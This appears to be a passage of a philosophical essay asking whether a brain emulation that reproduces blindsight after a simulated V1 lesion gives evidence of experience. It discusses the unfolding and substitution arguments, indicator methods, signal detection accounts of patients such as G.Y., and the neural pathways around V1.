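On these assumptions, the lesion would take the woman from something like superblindsight to ordinary blindsight on her left side. She would say that her sight had gone, and if the operator switched V1 back on, she would say that it had returned. Both reports would reflect a real change in her access to visual information, but she would have had no experience at any point.

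Block's main purpose in the paper is to expose the related mistake of inferring from blindsight that experience is what makes information usable. Blindsight patients seem to lack visual experience on one side, and they also can't use the information there in reasoning. But they have lost access to that information too, which alone could explain the failure.

One difficulty for the skeptic is that superblindsight is believable largely because the patient reports it. Block asks his readers to take the man's word that he doesn't see the X. If they took the emulated woman's word too, they would conclude that she did see it, at least before the lesion. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, also denies that Block's examples show experience and access occurring separately. He thinks the two terms refer to the same psychological phenomenon on some contestable but not implausible readings.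 On those readings, an emulation with full access would have experience too.

### The unfolding argument

If experience can vary while reports stay the same, it is hard to see how reports could show that a theory of experience is correct. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) raises this as an objection to IIT and to any other theory that identifies experience with a particular causal structure.

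Their argument relies on a mathematical result that for any recurrent neural network, there is a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, to any desired accuracy. Signals in a recurrent network can loop back to neurons they have already passed through, while signals in a feedforward network travel only one way. The conversion, called unfolding, can be pictured as giving each moment of the recurrent network's activity its own layer of neurons. The feedforward version usually needs far more neurons, but its φ under IIT is zero.

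Doerig and colleagues imagine replacing the recurrent network that processes sound in someone's brain with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says she enjoys the sound of rain and performs exactly as before in every hearing experiment. Engineers could in principle do the same for a whole brain. The resulting person would describe her experiences as we do, but according to IIT she wouldn't have any.

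A designer can also make a feedforward network's φ as high as they like without changing its behavior. They insert a device with an enormous φ, then add neurons that cancel the device's effect on the output. With the right device, the system could even report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

Doerig and colleagues argue that science has to rely on reports because nobody can assume in advance which brain activity indicates consciousness. A supporter of IIT can either accept that the feedforward person is conscious, which makes the theory false, or insist that she isn't, which puts the theory outside science because no experiment on her behavior could show it. Measures inspired by IIT do separate waking patients from those in a coma, but Doerig and colleagues explain this differently. Recurrent wiring is efficient and a brain has to fit inside a skull, so the causal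 structure that IIT describes may accompany consciousness in people without being consciousness itself.

Lesions don't easily avoid this problem. Doerig and colleagues treat electrical stimulation of the brain as one more input, and a lesion can be treated similarly. Before unfolding a network, an engineer could give every neuron an extra input that switches it off. If switching off the original network's V1 made it show blindsight, using the corresponding switches would make the unfolded version show it too. An operator would have to look inside the networks to tell them apart.

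### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, give a more general version. Let o stand for the data from an experiment. A theory of consciousness predicts from some of the data, such as a brain scan, which experiences the subject might be having. Call this set pred(o). The experimenter infers from other data, usually the subject's report, which experience the subject is having. Call this experience inf(o). If inf(o) isn't in pred(o), the theory is false.

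Suppose the theory's predictions and the inferences from reports are independent, so that the data about the subject's insides can change while her reports stay the same. In any experiment where the prediction agrees with the inference, we could then replace the subject with a system that gives identical reports but differs inside in a way that changes the prediction. The inference would stay the same, so the two would now disagree. Kleiner and Hoel show that such a substitute falsifies any theory that makes even minimally informative predictions. If instead the predictions depend strictly on the same data as the inferences, the two can never disagree, and no experiment could falsify the theory.

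A brain emulation would be a substitute of this kind. After the same lesion to V1, a patient and her emulation both stop reporting lights on the left. IIT predicts that the patient has lost some visual experience, but that the emulation, running on an ordinary computer, never had any. An experimenter who trusts both sets of reports has to reject IIT. If he trusts only the patient's, he can keep the theory, but he needs a reason other than the reports for treating the two differently.

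The argument may also count against people who think the emulation has experience. Doerig and colleagues believe that functional theories escape the problem, because unfolding a network preserves the functions that matter. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functional theories face it too, because a program can be replaced with the shortest program that computes the same function. If a functional theory's predictions about consciousness differ between the two programs, the substitution falsifies the theory. If they never differ, the details of the original program don't matter, and the theory is trivial. Someone who thinks that experience requires the brain's neuron-by-neuron organization seems to be in the same position as a supporter of IIT, because a much shorter program might give the same reports without that organization. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute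 for Functionalism*, rejects this kind of extension, offering a proof that no such substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories.

Supporters of IIT answer that the critics leave out the only reports people can check against experience, which are their own. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) makes this point about healthy adults and adds that nothing comparable would validate the substitute's reports. On this view, researchers should judge a theory by how well it explains human consciousness, then apply the best theory to machines. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarizes a related defense, that researchers can fairly use what they know about a human's internal structure when comparing her with a black box that behaves the same way.

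This seems reasonable for people, whose brains are alike enough that we can learn about one person's experience from another's reports. It is less helpful for an emulation, because whether the theory counts it as conscious depends on a difference between brains and computers that nobody can check by experiencing both. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that the defense fails even for people. If IIT makes experience irrelevant to what anyone reports, then nobody can trust reports about first-person experience. But IIT starts from axioms about what every experience is like, and those axioms rest on such reports.

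Even if the unfolding and substitution arguments defeat IIT, they only remove one reason for thinking that the emulation lacks experience, and don't make a match between patient and emulation direct evidence of experience. Doerig and colleagues also agree with the skeptic that behavioral experiments can't distinguish systems with identical inputs and outputs.

### Replaying a brain

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) raise a problem for the idea that running the right computation is enough for experience. They simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated only one node and made only one neuron fire. They assumed, for the sake of argument, that the computation triggered by green light gave the system an experience of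 green, and invited readers who found it too simple to substitute a more complicated one.

They recorded the voltage of every cortical neuron during the green light, then used a simulated voltage clamp to play the recording back into the same neurons. The clamp compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference. When they showed the system red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired as if the light were green.

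When they showed the system green light, the neurons' activity already matched the recording, so the clamp injected nothing. The neurons affected each other as they would have without it. But with the clamp on, the system could not have responded differently to another color. Many functionalists think that experience depends on a system's whole organization, including how it would respond to other inputs. These functionalists seem forced to accept that switching on the clamp could change or remove the experience of green without changing the brain's activity.

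A functionalist can avoid this by denying that the unused responses matter. Then a sequence of states alone would be enough for experience, and critics have argued that even a rock goes through sequences that someone could interpret as a computation. Gidon and colleagues think this dilemma is a problem for computational functionalism. But the functionalist can also accept the first result and deny that it is absurd. A car with locked steering may follow a straight road exactly as it would with the steering free, but it has lost the ability to turn. Chalmers could agree, since the clamp changes functional organization as he defines it.

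IIT has a similar consequence. The clamp greatly reduces φ, even when the neurons' activity is unchanged, because it restricts the states they could enter. Gidon and colleagues don't consider this a formal challenge to IIT, because the theory is about what a system is, not what it does. IIT also implies that a brain could be conscious while all its neurons were silent, as long as they could still affect each other. In a real brain, then, neurons that happen to be silent differ from neurons that can't fire, although both might briefly leave the rest of the brain with the same inputs.

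A lesion test can distinguish a running emulation from a replay. Gidon and colleagues report that their replay worked equally well when they disconnected or rewired the neurons. If an operator cut the connections leading out of V1 during a replay of the emulated woman's brain, her other neurons would follow the recording, and she would still say that she saw the light. In a running emulation, the cut would change what those neurons did, and her answer might change. The operator has to choose the lesion after the recording ends, because a recording made with the same lesion already in place would also show blindsight.

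If the woman's answers change in the right way under new lesions, then interactions among the simulated neurons are producing them, and she isn't a recording. This would satisfy a functionalist who worried that a replay lacked the right organization. It wouldn't satisfy Seth, since a running emulation is no more alive than a recording. It wouldn't satisfy a supporter of IIT either, because the 117-gate computer also isn't a recording. It computes each new state of the four gates as it runs, but its φ as a whole is still zero.

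## The case that a match checks the model and counts only through a theory

The same lesion result can therefore satisfy a functionalist and make no difference to Seth or to a supporter of IIT. People who take a middle position think both reactions are reasonable. They consider a dissociation good evidence about how the emulation is organized, but think that a theory of consciousness is needed to determine what that organization implies about experience. They think support for the theory has to come from elsewhere, mainly research on people.

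### Checking the copy

Linssen and Koene propose judging an emulation by its fidelity, meaning how closely its characteristics match those of the person whose brain was scanned. Some of their tests measure how often the network's neurons fire, how strongly their firing is correlated, and how complex the network's response to an outside stimulus is. Others assess the emulated person, who might solve mazes, redraw an abstract figure from memory, or take the Stroop test, in which she names the ink color of the word "red" printed in green. They also borrow a few items from consciousness research, including one on whether she understands scenes from a movie.

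They call even a comprehensive battery "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity. They assume from the start that a good enough emulation would have experience, so they don't offer the battery as a test of whether it does.

The battery includes no simulated lesion or anesthetic. Its only drug test uses simulated pharmacology to induce mystical experiences, which the emulated person then rates on a questionnaire. The closest thing to a lesion in the paper is a possible accident in which the software that traces the wiring misses some synapses, which might give the emulated person amnesia.

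So nearly all the tests are for an intact brain, which can hide errors. Suppose the builders made the connections that bypass V1 much too strong. While V1 works, its signals dominate and the woman's eyesight tests as normal. When the operator switches V1 off, she has only the bypass left and sees far too well for someone with her injury. *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, makes the general point that a model's parameters are hard to determine from passive recordings, so modelers need data from causal interventions. A simulated anesthetic would similarly test parameters that may have little effect until a drug changes them.

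The person who supplied the scan presumably never had the simulated stroke, so nobody knows how she would have behaved after it. Linssen and Koene allow comparison with typical brains as well as with the original individual, but there may be no typical result here. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien and colleagues, 2022) describes patients who can identify things on the blind side without being aware of them, others who can do so and also feel that something is there, and a third, more disputed group who have the feeling but perform at chance. A match can only show that the emulation falls within the range of patients with similar damage, which proves less the wider that range is.

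### V1 damage under four theories

Theories of consciousness disagree about what V1 damage takes away. The operator of an emulation can record every neuron, so most of these theories give the operator something definite to look for after the lesion.

According to global workspace theory, specialized systems such as vision, memory and movement compete to put information into a shared store of limited capacity. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) calls this step uptake. In the next step, which it calls broadcast, the information goes out to many systems at once. Broadcast requires the signal to reach a threshold for "ignition", as *Illuminating consciousness* puts it. After V1 damage, signals about the light still reach other visual areas by routes around V1. These signals may be strong enough to guide pointing but too weak for ignition. *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*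 explains blindsight similarly, as a failure of the visual areas to synchronize with the rest of the network.

If this is right, the operator should find that no sustained activity across the frontal and parietal cortex carries information about the light. Brain scans of patients give this some support. *The nature of blindsight* reviews scans in which part of the frontal cortex was active in the kind of blindsight that includes some awareness, but not in the kind without it.

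*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes higher-order theories as holding that a perceptual state becomes conscious when another mechanism in the brain monitors it. On this view, the woman's brain would fail to represent her as seeing a light, though the visual signal itself might still be fairly strong. One proposal is that V1 damage disrupts the monitoring system, which would explain why patients are so reluctant to say "yes" and why their confidence is such a poor guide to their accuracy.

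Finding that representation would be hard even with a record of every neuron, because researchers can't yet decode spikes in general, as Linssen and Koene point out. The operator would have to identify it before the lesion, and without relying on whatever activity comes just before the emulation says "I see it". That activity would be missing whenever the emulation said it saw nothing, so a theory tested this way could never fail.

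Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory divides vision into two stages. Signals first travel forward from V1 through the later visual areas, which detect features such as edges without any conscious experience. The later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, including V1, and this feedback produces conscious vision. Without V1, the feedback has nothing to return to. Some forward processing survives by other routes, and in macaques 20 to 30 percent of cells in the visual areas beyond V1 still respond after V1 is removed.

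This explains pointing without seeing quite well, but not why some patients have a feeling of something in the blind field. Researchers also made the patient G.Y. see flashes there by magnetically stimulating his brain so that motion areas on both sides worked in synchrony. A supporter can suggest that feedback to V2, the next visual area, is enough for a weaker kind of awareness. *The nature of blindsight* finds no evidence that such feedback loops survive in these patients. In an emulation, the operator could check whether they do.

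The operator could also leave V1 in place and remove only the connections that return to it. Lamme (2020) argues in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* that the step from unconscious to conscious seeing depends on perceptual organization, which includes grouping elements and separating a figure from its background. So after the cut, the operator should ask the woman whether anything looks different and also test whether she can still pick out a textured square from a textured background.

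Under IIT, the operator has no simulated event to look for, because only the patient's stroke removes causal structure that matters to experience. The emulation contains a map of the brain's connections, so it might in principle help researchers estimate how much of that structure the stroke removed. But the calculation needs a table of states, which for just 300 on-off units would have about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

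| Theory | What should be missing after V1 damage | Finding that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Broadcast of information about the light | Full broadcast of what the light looks like, but she denies seeing it |
| Higher-order | A representation of herself as seeing the light | The representation is normal, but she denies seeing the light |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback to V1 | She reports normal sight with all feedback in the visual cortex cut |
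| Integrated information | Part of the patient's physical causal structure | The patient stops seeing, but the structure is unchanged |

These findings could count against a theory even if the emulation had no experience, because it would still be useful in the same way as a very good brain scan. If the copy is faithful, whatever the operator finds in it is probably happening in patients too, and most researchers already give weight to what patients say about their own sight.

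Reports can't settle every disagreement, though. Suppose the operator leaves V1 and its feedback alone but cuts the pathways from the visual cortex to the frontal lobes. According to global workspace theory, the woman would lose her visual experience, because loops among visual areas aren't enough without a connection to the wider network. According to recurrent processing theory, she might keep it but be unable to say so. Either way, she would say that she saw nothing, and so would a patient with the same injury. Even a perfect match between their reports therefore wouldn't help decide between the theories.

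The choice of theory therefore matters a great deal, but researchers haven't agreed on one. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) describes a field divided between sensory theories, which place consciousness in perceptual processing, and cognitive theories, which require further processing of what is perceived. Both kinds have experimental support.

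### The indicator method

Without an agreed theory, researchers can check a system against several. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long, used six scientific theories to draw up fourteen indicators. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes these as properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. Examples include a global workspace and a mechanism that monitors the system's own perceptions. Long told Scientific American that checking for an indicator would involve examining the system's architecture and how information moves through it.

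The report adopts computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This is the view that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and IIT conflicts with it. In *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, Simon and Long (2023) explain that an indicator's weight depends on how closely the system's functions resemble those in the theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how likely computational functionalism is to be true. They prefer this method to behavioral tests because designers can train a system to imitate human behavior. Butlin, Long and colleagues updated the method in 2025. In their approach, an indicator shifts the probability that a system is conscious without settling the question (*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, 2025).

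An emulation should be easier to assess for consciousness than a language model. People can argue over whether some part of a language model counts as a workspace, but the operator of an emulation knows which part of the brain each component came from. A faithful emulation of a healthy person would presumably have every indicator that the person has.

A V1 lesion wouldn't remove any of the major indicators. The woman would still have a workspace, monitor her own perceptions, and see normally on her right. The indicators are for deciding whether a system is conscious at all, while a lesion test is for deciding whether she is conscious of a particular light. The two are fairly compatible. If lights on her right reach the workspace and lights on her left don't, someone who accepts both global workspace theory and computational functionalism has good reason to think she experiences only the lights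 on her right. Someone who rejects either view learns only where the signals went.

I think the main weakness of the middle position is that it needs more than research on people can provide. Such research might show that broadcast separates the seen lights from the unseen ones. But, like the monkey experiments, it can't show whether broadcast would be enough for consciousness in software, so the middle position also needs an argument such as Chalmers's. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* challenges the indicator method on related grounds, questioning both computational functionalism and whether we can judge that a particular AI is conscious.

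Avoiding theories altogether may not be possible. Birch tries to avoid them with his facilitation hypothesis, but *Representational markers of consciousness* argues that the hypothesis has theoretical biases of its own. Birch's cluster of abilities could appear in animals that aren't conscious if a higher-order theory is true, and could be absent in conscious animals if a local recurrence theory is true.

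Numerical models show how much the choice of theory matters. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a model that combines a person's confidence in different theories with evidence about a system. For current language models, its output ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They present this range as a demonstration of sensitivity, not an estimate. The model gives more weight to evidence about fine-grained organization than to surface behavior, and a lesion test on an emulation would provide evidence about fine-grained organization.

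### An emulation that still sees

If a match supports experience only through a theory, the same should hold for a mismatch counting against it. An easy mistake is to count a match as some evidence of experience but a mismatch as evidence only that the emulation is unlike a person.

Suppose the operator switches off the emulated woman's right V1 and she notices no change. She points to lights on her left, names their colors and says she sees them as clearly as before. Unlike the blind patients who insist that they can see, she is right about what is there. After confirming that V1 is silent, the operator would have to conclude that she has failed the test as a copy of a human brain, because detailed visual information is reaching her speech by a route that people don't have, or have only weakly.

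The failed match doesn't show that she lacks experience. On global workspace theory, her brain still broadcasts information about the light, so if software can be conscious, she probably still sees it. The same is true on higher-order theories if she represents herself as seeing. On recurrent processing theory, it depends on whether feedback among her remaining visual areas is enough for experience, and on IIT the result makes no difference. So on two of the four theories, the failed match is evidence that she experiences more than a patient would.

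The mice that regained their sight without V1 are an animal precedent. They may differ from people in this respect, but that gives us little reason to think they never had visual experience.

Still, a complete asymmetry is impossible, because the probability of experience before the test has to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If a match would raise the probability, a mismatch must lower it, though the two changes can differ in size.

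In the earlier invented example, the chance that the right organization is enough for experience was 0.5. If a failed match cuts the chance that the emulation has that organization from 0.4 to 0.1, the probability of experience falls from 0.2 to 0.05. This calculation assumes that an emulation without the right organization has no experience, which is very strict, since it gives a slightly inaccurate brain no more chance of experience than a brick. Someone might think instead that, if organization is enough, an emulation with somewhat wrong organization would still have a 0.8 chance of some experience.

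| Her view of a somewhat inaccurate emulation | Before the test | After a good match (0.4 becomes 0.9) | After a failed match (0.4 becomes 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never has experience | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Has experience with probability 0.8, if organization is enough | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

On the more lenient view, neither result is much evidence about whether the emulation has any experience. A failed match is still strong evidence against the narrower claim that the lesion took away the woman's sight on the left.

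*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) treats presence and absence similarly, with a missing feature counting most against consciousness when conscious systems nearly always have it. Under one of the model's settings, about 98 percent of conscious systems and 89 percent of unconscious ones have a given feature. Finding the feature then multiplies the odds of consciousness by only about 1.1, while finding it absent divides them by about 7. For a failed V1 test to count that heavily, nearly every conscious system would have to go blind without V1. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and octopuses have no V1.

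If the lesioned woman denied seeing the lights and pointed at random, she would have failed to reproduce blindsight. The fault would probably be in the routes around V1, and on most of these theories she would lack visual experience on that side, as the patient does.

It would be more worrying if the operator blocked broadcast throughout her brain and she still chatted about the lights. This could happen if the builders had repaired her speech with a language model trained on her diary. Someone who accepts global workspace theory would then have reason to doubt that anything she had said about her sight, even before the lesion, was evidence of experience.

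## Whether blindsight and neglect separate processing from experience

An operator can't say that the emulated woman matches real patients until someone has established what those patients can do and what they experience. Researchers largely agree about what the patients can do but have argued since the early 1980s about what the patients experience, and the answer changes what the test measures. If people with blindsight see nothing on the blind side, damage to V1 separates visual processing from visual experience. If they see a little but are reluctant to say so, the damage may only separate processing from report, and an emulation that denied seeing the lights might also see a little.

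### D.B., G.Y. and T.N.

In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights in the blind left field of D.B., who had a lesion in his right V1, and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed each light had been. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements matched the lights' positions only weakly. When he reached with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He also distinguished an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

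This sounds like richer vision than D.B. had. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), recounts Weiskrantz's later finding that D.B. did no better than chance when the lines in two figures had the same orientations, such as a triangle with straight sides and one with curved sides. He had probably told the X from the O by the slant of the X's lines, without seeing either as a shape.

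G.Y. lost nearly all of his left V1 after a traffic accident at age eight and is blind in his right visual field. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey gave him yes-no and forced-choice tasks like those Yoshida and Isa later gave their monkeys, except that he chose between two time intervals instead of two positions. Like the monkeys, he was more sensitive to stationary stimuli on his blind side in the forced-choice task than in the yes-no task, even after a correction for the extra information that two intervals provide. People with undamaged vision showed no such gap, and neither did G.Y. on his sighted side. But when Azzopardi and Cowey tested his blind side with moving stimuli in 1998, the gap disappeared.

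In 2007 Navindra Persaud and colleagues asked G.Y. to bet on his answers. On 70 percent of trials he correctly judged whether a stimulus was present on his blind side, but he bet optimally only 48 percent of the time. Persaud's group took this as an objective sign that he was unaware of what he was detecting. Phillips replies that under their rules betting high was never the worse strategy, even when G.Y. knew nothing about a particular trial. His low bets might therefore show only that he disliked risking money.

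T.N. lost V1 on both sides, so he has no intact half of the visual field to rely on. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008 that he walked down a corridor unaided, avoiding the obstacles. *Unconscious knowledge* describes this as more interesting than correct guessing, because nobody forced a choice on him. The walk also counts against the common claim that patients use blind-side information only when an experimenter prompts them. But T.N. wasn't reporting on each obstacle as he passed it, so his walk is better evidence of what people with blindsight can do than of what they experience.

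### How a cautious observer can look blind

Signal detection theory can explain blindsight without unconscious vision. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 1. Her internal signal averages 0 when there is no light and 1 when there is a light, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She says "seen" only if the signal is above 2.

The signal from a light gets above 2 only when it is at least one standard deviation above its own average, which happens about 16 percent of the time. She therefore denies seeing about 84 percent of the lights. She says "seen" on about 2 percent of blank trials.

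The experimenter then shows her two intervals, one of them with a light, and she picks the one with the stronger signal. Her criterion no longer affects her choice. The signal from the interval with the light minus the signal from the other has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add. She is correct whenever this difference is above 0, so her accuracy is Φ(1/√2), or about 76 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

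| Criterion, with d′ = 1 | Says "seen" when there is a light | Says "seen" when there is none | Correct in two-interval choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no bias) | 69% | 31% | 76% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% | 76% |
| 2.37 (close to G.Y.'s) | 9% | 1% | 76% |

The last row uses G.Y.'s criterion from Azzopardi and Cowey's 1998 study. They put it at 1.867 above the midpoint between the two averages, which is 2.37 on the scale used here if his d′ was about 1. An observer with these values would deny seeing more than 90% of the lights but still choose the right interval three-quarters of the time.

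A strict criterion can also explain an odd result from 2008. Persaud and Cowey showed G.Y. a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him where it had *not* appeared. At high contrast, 62 percent of his answers were the place where it had appeared, almost as many as when they asked for that place directly (64 percent). They concluded that the information must be unconscious, since he would otherwise have used it to avoid choosing that place. Phillips suggests that G.Y. may have picked the place with the stronger signal as usual and switched to the other only when he was sure he had seen something, which would be rare with such a strict criterion.

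The example doesn't explain why G.Y. did better in forced choices with stationary stimuli than his yes-no sensitivity predicted. An observer whose yes-no sensitivity (d′) is 1 should be right in 76 percent of forced choices, however strict her criterion is. G.Y. may have done better because his criterion varied from trial to trial. If the observer's criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1, this adds to the noise in her yes-no answers and lowers her apparent d′ from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. Her forced choices don't depend on the criterion, so their accuracy doesn't change. Azzopardi and Cowey proposed this explanation themselves in 2001, and they found that G.Y.'s answers depended on his previous answers roughly as it predicts.

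A strict criterion also doesn't explain poor confidence judgments. When the two signals differ a lot, the observer should feel surer of her choice, and she is also more likely to be right. In the worked example, this gives a Type 2 sensitivity of about 0.72. If a patient chose equally well but had a Type 2 sensitivity near 0.5, there would have to be another explanation, which might simply be that the information faded before she rated her confidence.

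### Phillips's case for degraded vision

Phillips argues that people with blindsight see consciously on the blind side, but their vision there is so poor and so unlike normal sight that they rarely acknowledge it. If so, they should report more awareness when something relaxes their criterion for saying they saw something.

There is a fair amount of evidence that blindsight and neglect separate processing from experience. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at many points in G.Y.'s blind field. He hardly ever pressed a button when told to press it if he saw something, but he pressed it over large parts of the same area when told to press it if he was *aware* of something. In another experiment, G.Y. knew where the stimulus would appear. At two of the locations, he was right on 97 and 98 percent of trials but reported awareness on 62 and 65 percent.

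The answers a patient can choose from also matter. In one experiment, a patient called S.L. could answer only "seen" or "guessed", and in another she used a four-level scale. Her "guessed" answers seemed to cover the scale's two lowest levels, no experience and weak experience. When she reported no experience, she performed at chance.

G.Y. says he has no sensation of color on his blind side, and has compared a moving stimulus there to "a black shadow moving on a black background". Alexander and Cowey found that he could still identify a blurred patch there as red or green with near-perfect accuracy when it appeared suddenly, but could not when they uncovered it slowly. In a similar test with red and blue, he scored 92 percent normally but 48 percent if he kept his eyes closed until after the colors had appeared. He seems to have noticed how strongly each color's appearance stood out and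 inferred the color from that.

If this is what G.Y.'s blind-side vision is like, with no colors, shapes or objects, he would naturally say that he doesn't see anything. Phillips adds other reasons for a strict criterion. The tests are long and boring, G.Y. has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, and he has worked for years with scientists who are interested in him because he is supposed to lack awareness. His criterion isn't wildly abnormal. Healthy people also tend to say "no" when stimuli are very hard to see, and the less sensitive they are, the stricter they tend to be.

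### Michel and Lau's reply

In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli on the blind side, but they doubt that this awareness makes the patients' answers correct. One patient, S.L., performed at chance in four of her five tasks but still reported awareness on more than half of the trials. Another, D.B., sometimes did better when the experimenters arranged conditions so that he reported no experience at all. Michel and Lau think patients may often know that something happened because they feel their eyes move toward it.

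Their main evidence is a 2011 study in which Persaud and colleagues showed G.Y. weaker stimuli on his good side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side. If the underlying signals were otherwise alike, his criterion for reporting awareness would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations stricter on the blind side. But he was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so general caution, boredom or a dislike of losing is unlikely to explain the difference. His blind-side bets also tracked his accuracy less closely, so he seems to have known that he was doing well overall but been less able to tell which answers were right.

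Phillips can say that the criterion differs between the two sides because the experiences differ. A person might read a traffic light equally well by its color or by the lamp's position, but the two cues would look different to her. Michel and Lau answer that healthy people struggle to keep separate criteria for different places at once. They also think that if G.Y. merely had unfamiliar experiences on the blind side, decades of practice should have taught him to judge them better.

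More basically, Michel and Lau suggest that a signal has to pass a *perceptual* criterion before it causes any experience at all, so a strict criterion need not be about what someone is willing to say. Neurons that respond to elephants, for example, sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't have faint experiences of elephants all the time. After damage to V1, the surviving signals might usually be too weak to pass the perceptual criterion. In the worked example, the observer says "no" to 84 percent of the lights. The yes-no data would be the same whether she had a faint experience of each of those lights that she didn't think worth mentioning or no experience of them.

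Some animal experiments support the idea that a shift in criterion can start in the visual system. Researchers manipulated V1 neurons in mice and made the animals more or less ready to respond, with little effect on their sensitivity. They did this unpredictably from one presentation to the next, probably too fast for the mice to change their strategy.

Phillips anticipates the perceptual criterion and gives two reasons for doing without it. First, one criterion is simpler than two. Second, changing "see" to "aware" in the instructions seems more likely to alter what G.Y. is willing to say than what he sees. The first reason is only as good as the simpler theory's fit to the data. The second is better, although Michel and Lau can attribute the extra "aware" answers to the feeling of eye movements.

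They also object that a patient can't use a vague sense of something happening to tell which of two features she is looking at. Alexander and Cowey's results largely answer this objection for color, because G.Y. could apparently use the strength of the feeling as a clue. He has also distinguished facial expressions in other experiments, but it's less clear that he could do that in the same way. The evidence seems to show that people with blindsight often have some awareness on the blind side, but not that they have it on every trial they get right.

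More recently, researchers have looked for signs of awareness that don't depend on a patient's willingness to say "yes". *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* uses eye measurements from people with damage to the visual pathways. It counts vague and even non-visual impressions of a stimulus as awareness, so it would classify some of G.Y.'s "feelings" differently from a study that asked only whether he saw anything. Such measurements would be easy to take from an emulation with simulated eyes, but researchers first have to establish what they indicate by comparing them with reports.

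If the builders had accidentally made the emulated woman too cautious, she might point to lights and deny seeing them even with her V1 intact. The dispute gives the operator a more demanding target. To match G.Y., she should also report awareness more often when the operator changes the wording, and should show the gap between yes-no and forced-choice sensitivity for stationary stimuli but not for moving ones. It would be hard to produce this whole pattern by accident. She could still have either kind of criterion, but the operator could look for the stage at which her signal stops having effects more directly than anyone can in G.Y.

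### The routes around V1

Most signals from the eyes reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus. Some LGN cells bypass V1 and connect directly to later visual areas, including hMT+, which responds to motion. A second route around V1 runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, and then the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus.

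In 2010, Michael Schmid and colleagues tested the role of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) in blindsight, using macaques that had lost part of V1. *Lamination, Borders, and Thalamic Projections of the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that high-contrast stimuli in the blind area still activated the later visual areas, and that the monkeys could locate them. When the researchers temporarily inactivated the LGN on the damaged side, this activity disappeared and the monkeys could no longer locate the stimuli.

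Studies of people also favor this route. Ajina, Pestilli and colleagues (2015), in *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway*, used brain scans to trace nerve fiber bundles in 17 patients who had lost V1 in adulthood and 9 healthy people. They found that blindsight was associated with an intact connection between the LGN and hMT+. Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate*, then measured brain activity in 14 patients as they watched moving stimuli. In those with blindsight, activity in hMT+ still varied with the speed of the motion and remained linked to activity in the LGN, a link that the patients without blindsight had lost.

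The other route also has support. *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia* mentions a study in which patients with damage to V1 kept some vision but patients with damage to the superior colliculus didn't. *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar* reports a direct test in macaques without V1, in which shutting down the pulvinar impaired their eye movements toward targets on the blind side. Monkeys may use the two routes for different tasks, since looking at a target and judging speed require different information. People may also depend on them to different degrees.

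Many patients have no blindsight. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* describes 12 people, blind in one half of the visual field, who took four forced-choice tests on detection, emotion, gender and shape. Every score was between 44 and 55 percent, and none differed significantly from chance.

Surviving islands of V1 may explain blindsight in some people, but others have shown it after losing V1 completely on the affected side. *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia* compared brain scans of 39 patients with their scores on up to three tests of vision in the blind field. The amount of V1 damage was unrelated to any of the scores. Patients with damage to hMT+ tended to do poorly on all three tests, especially motion detection, but some patients with an intact hMT+ had no remaining vision. The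 best predictor of poor vision was damage to part of the optic radiation, the bundle of fibers that carries signals from the LGN to the visual cortex. A stroke that destroys V1 often damages nearby fibers too, so whether someone has blindsight may depend largely on what else the stroke damaged.

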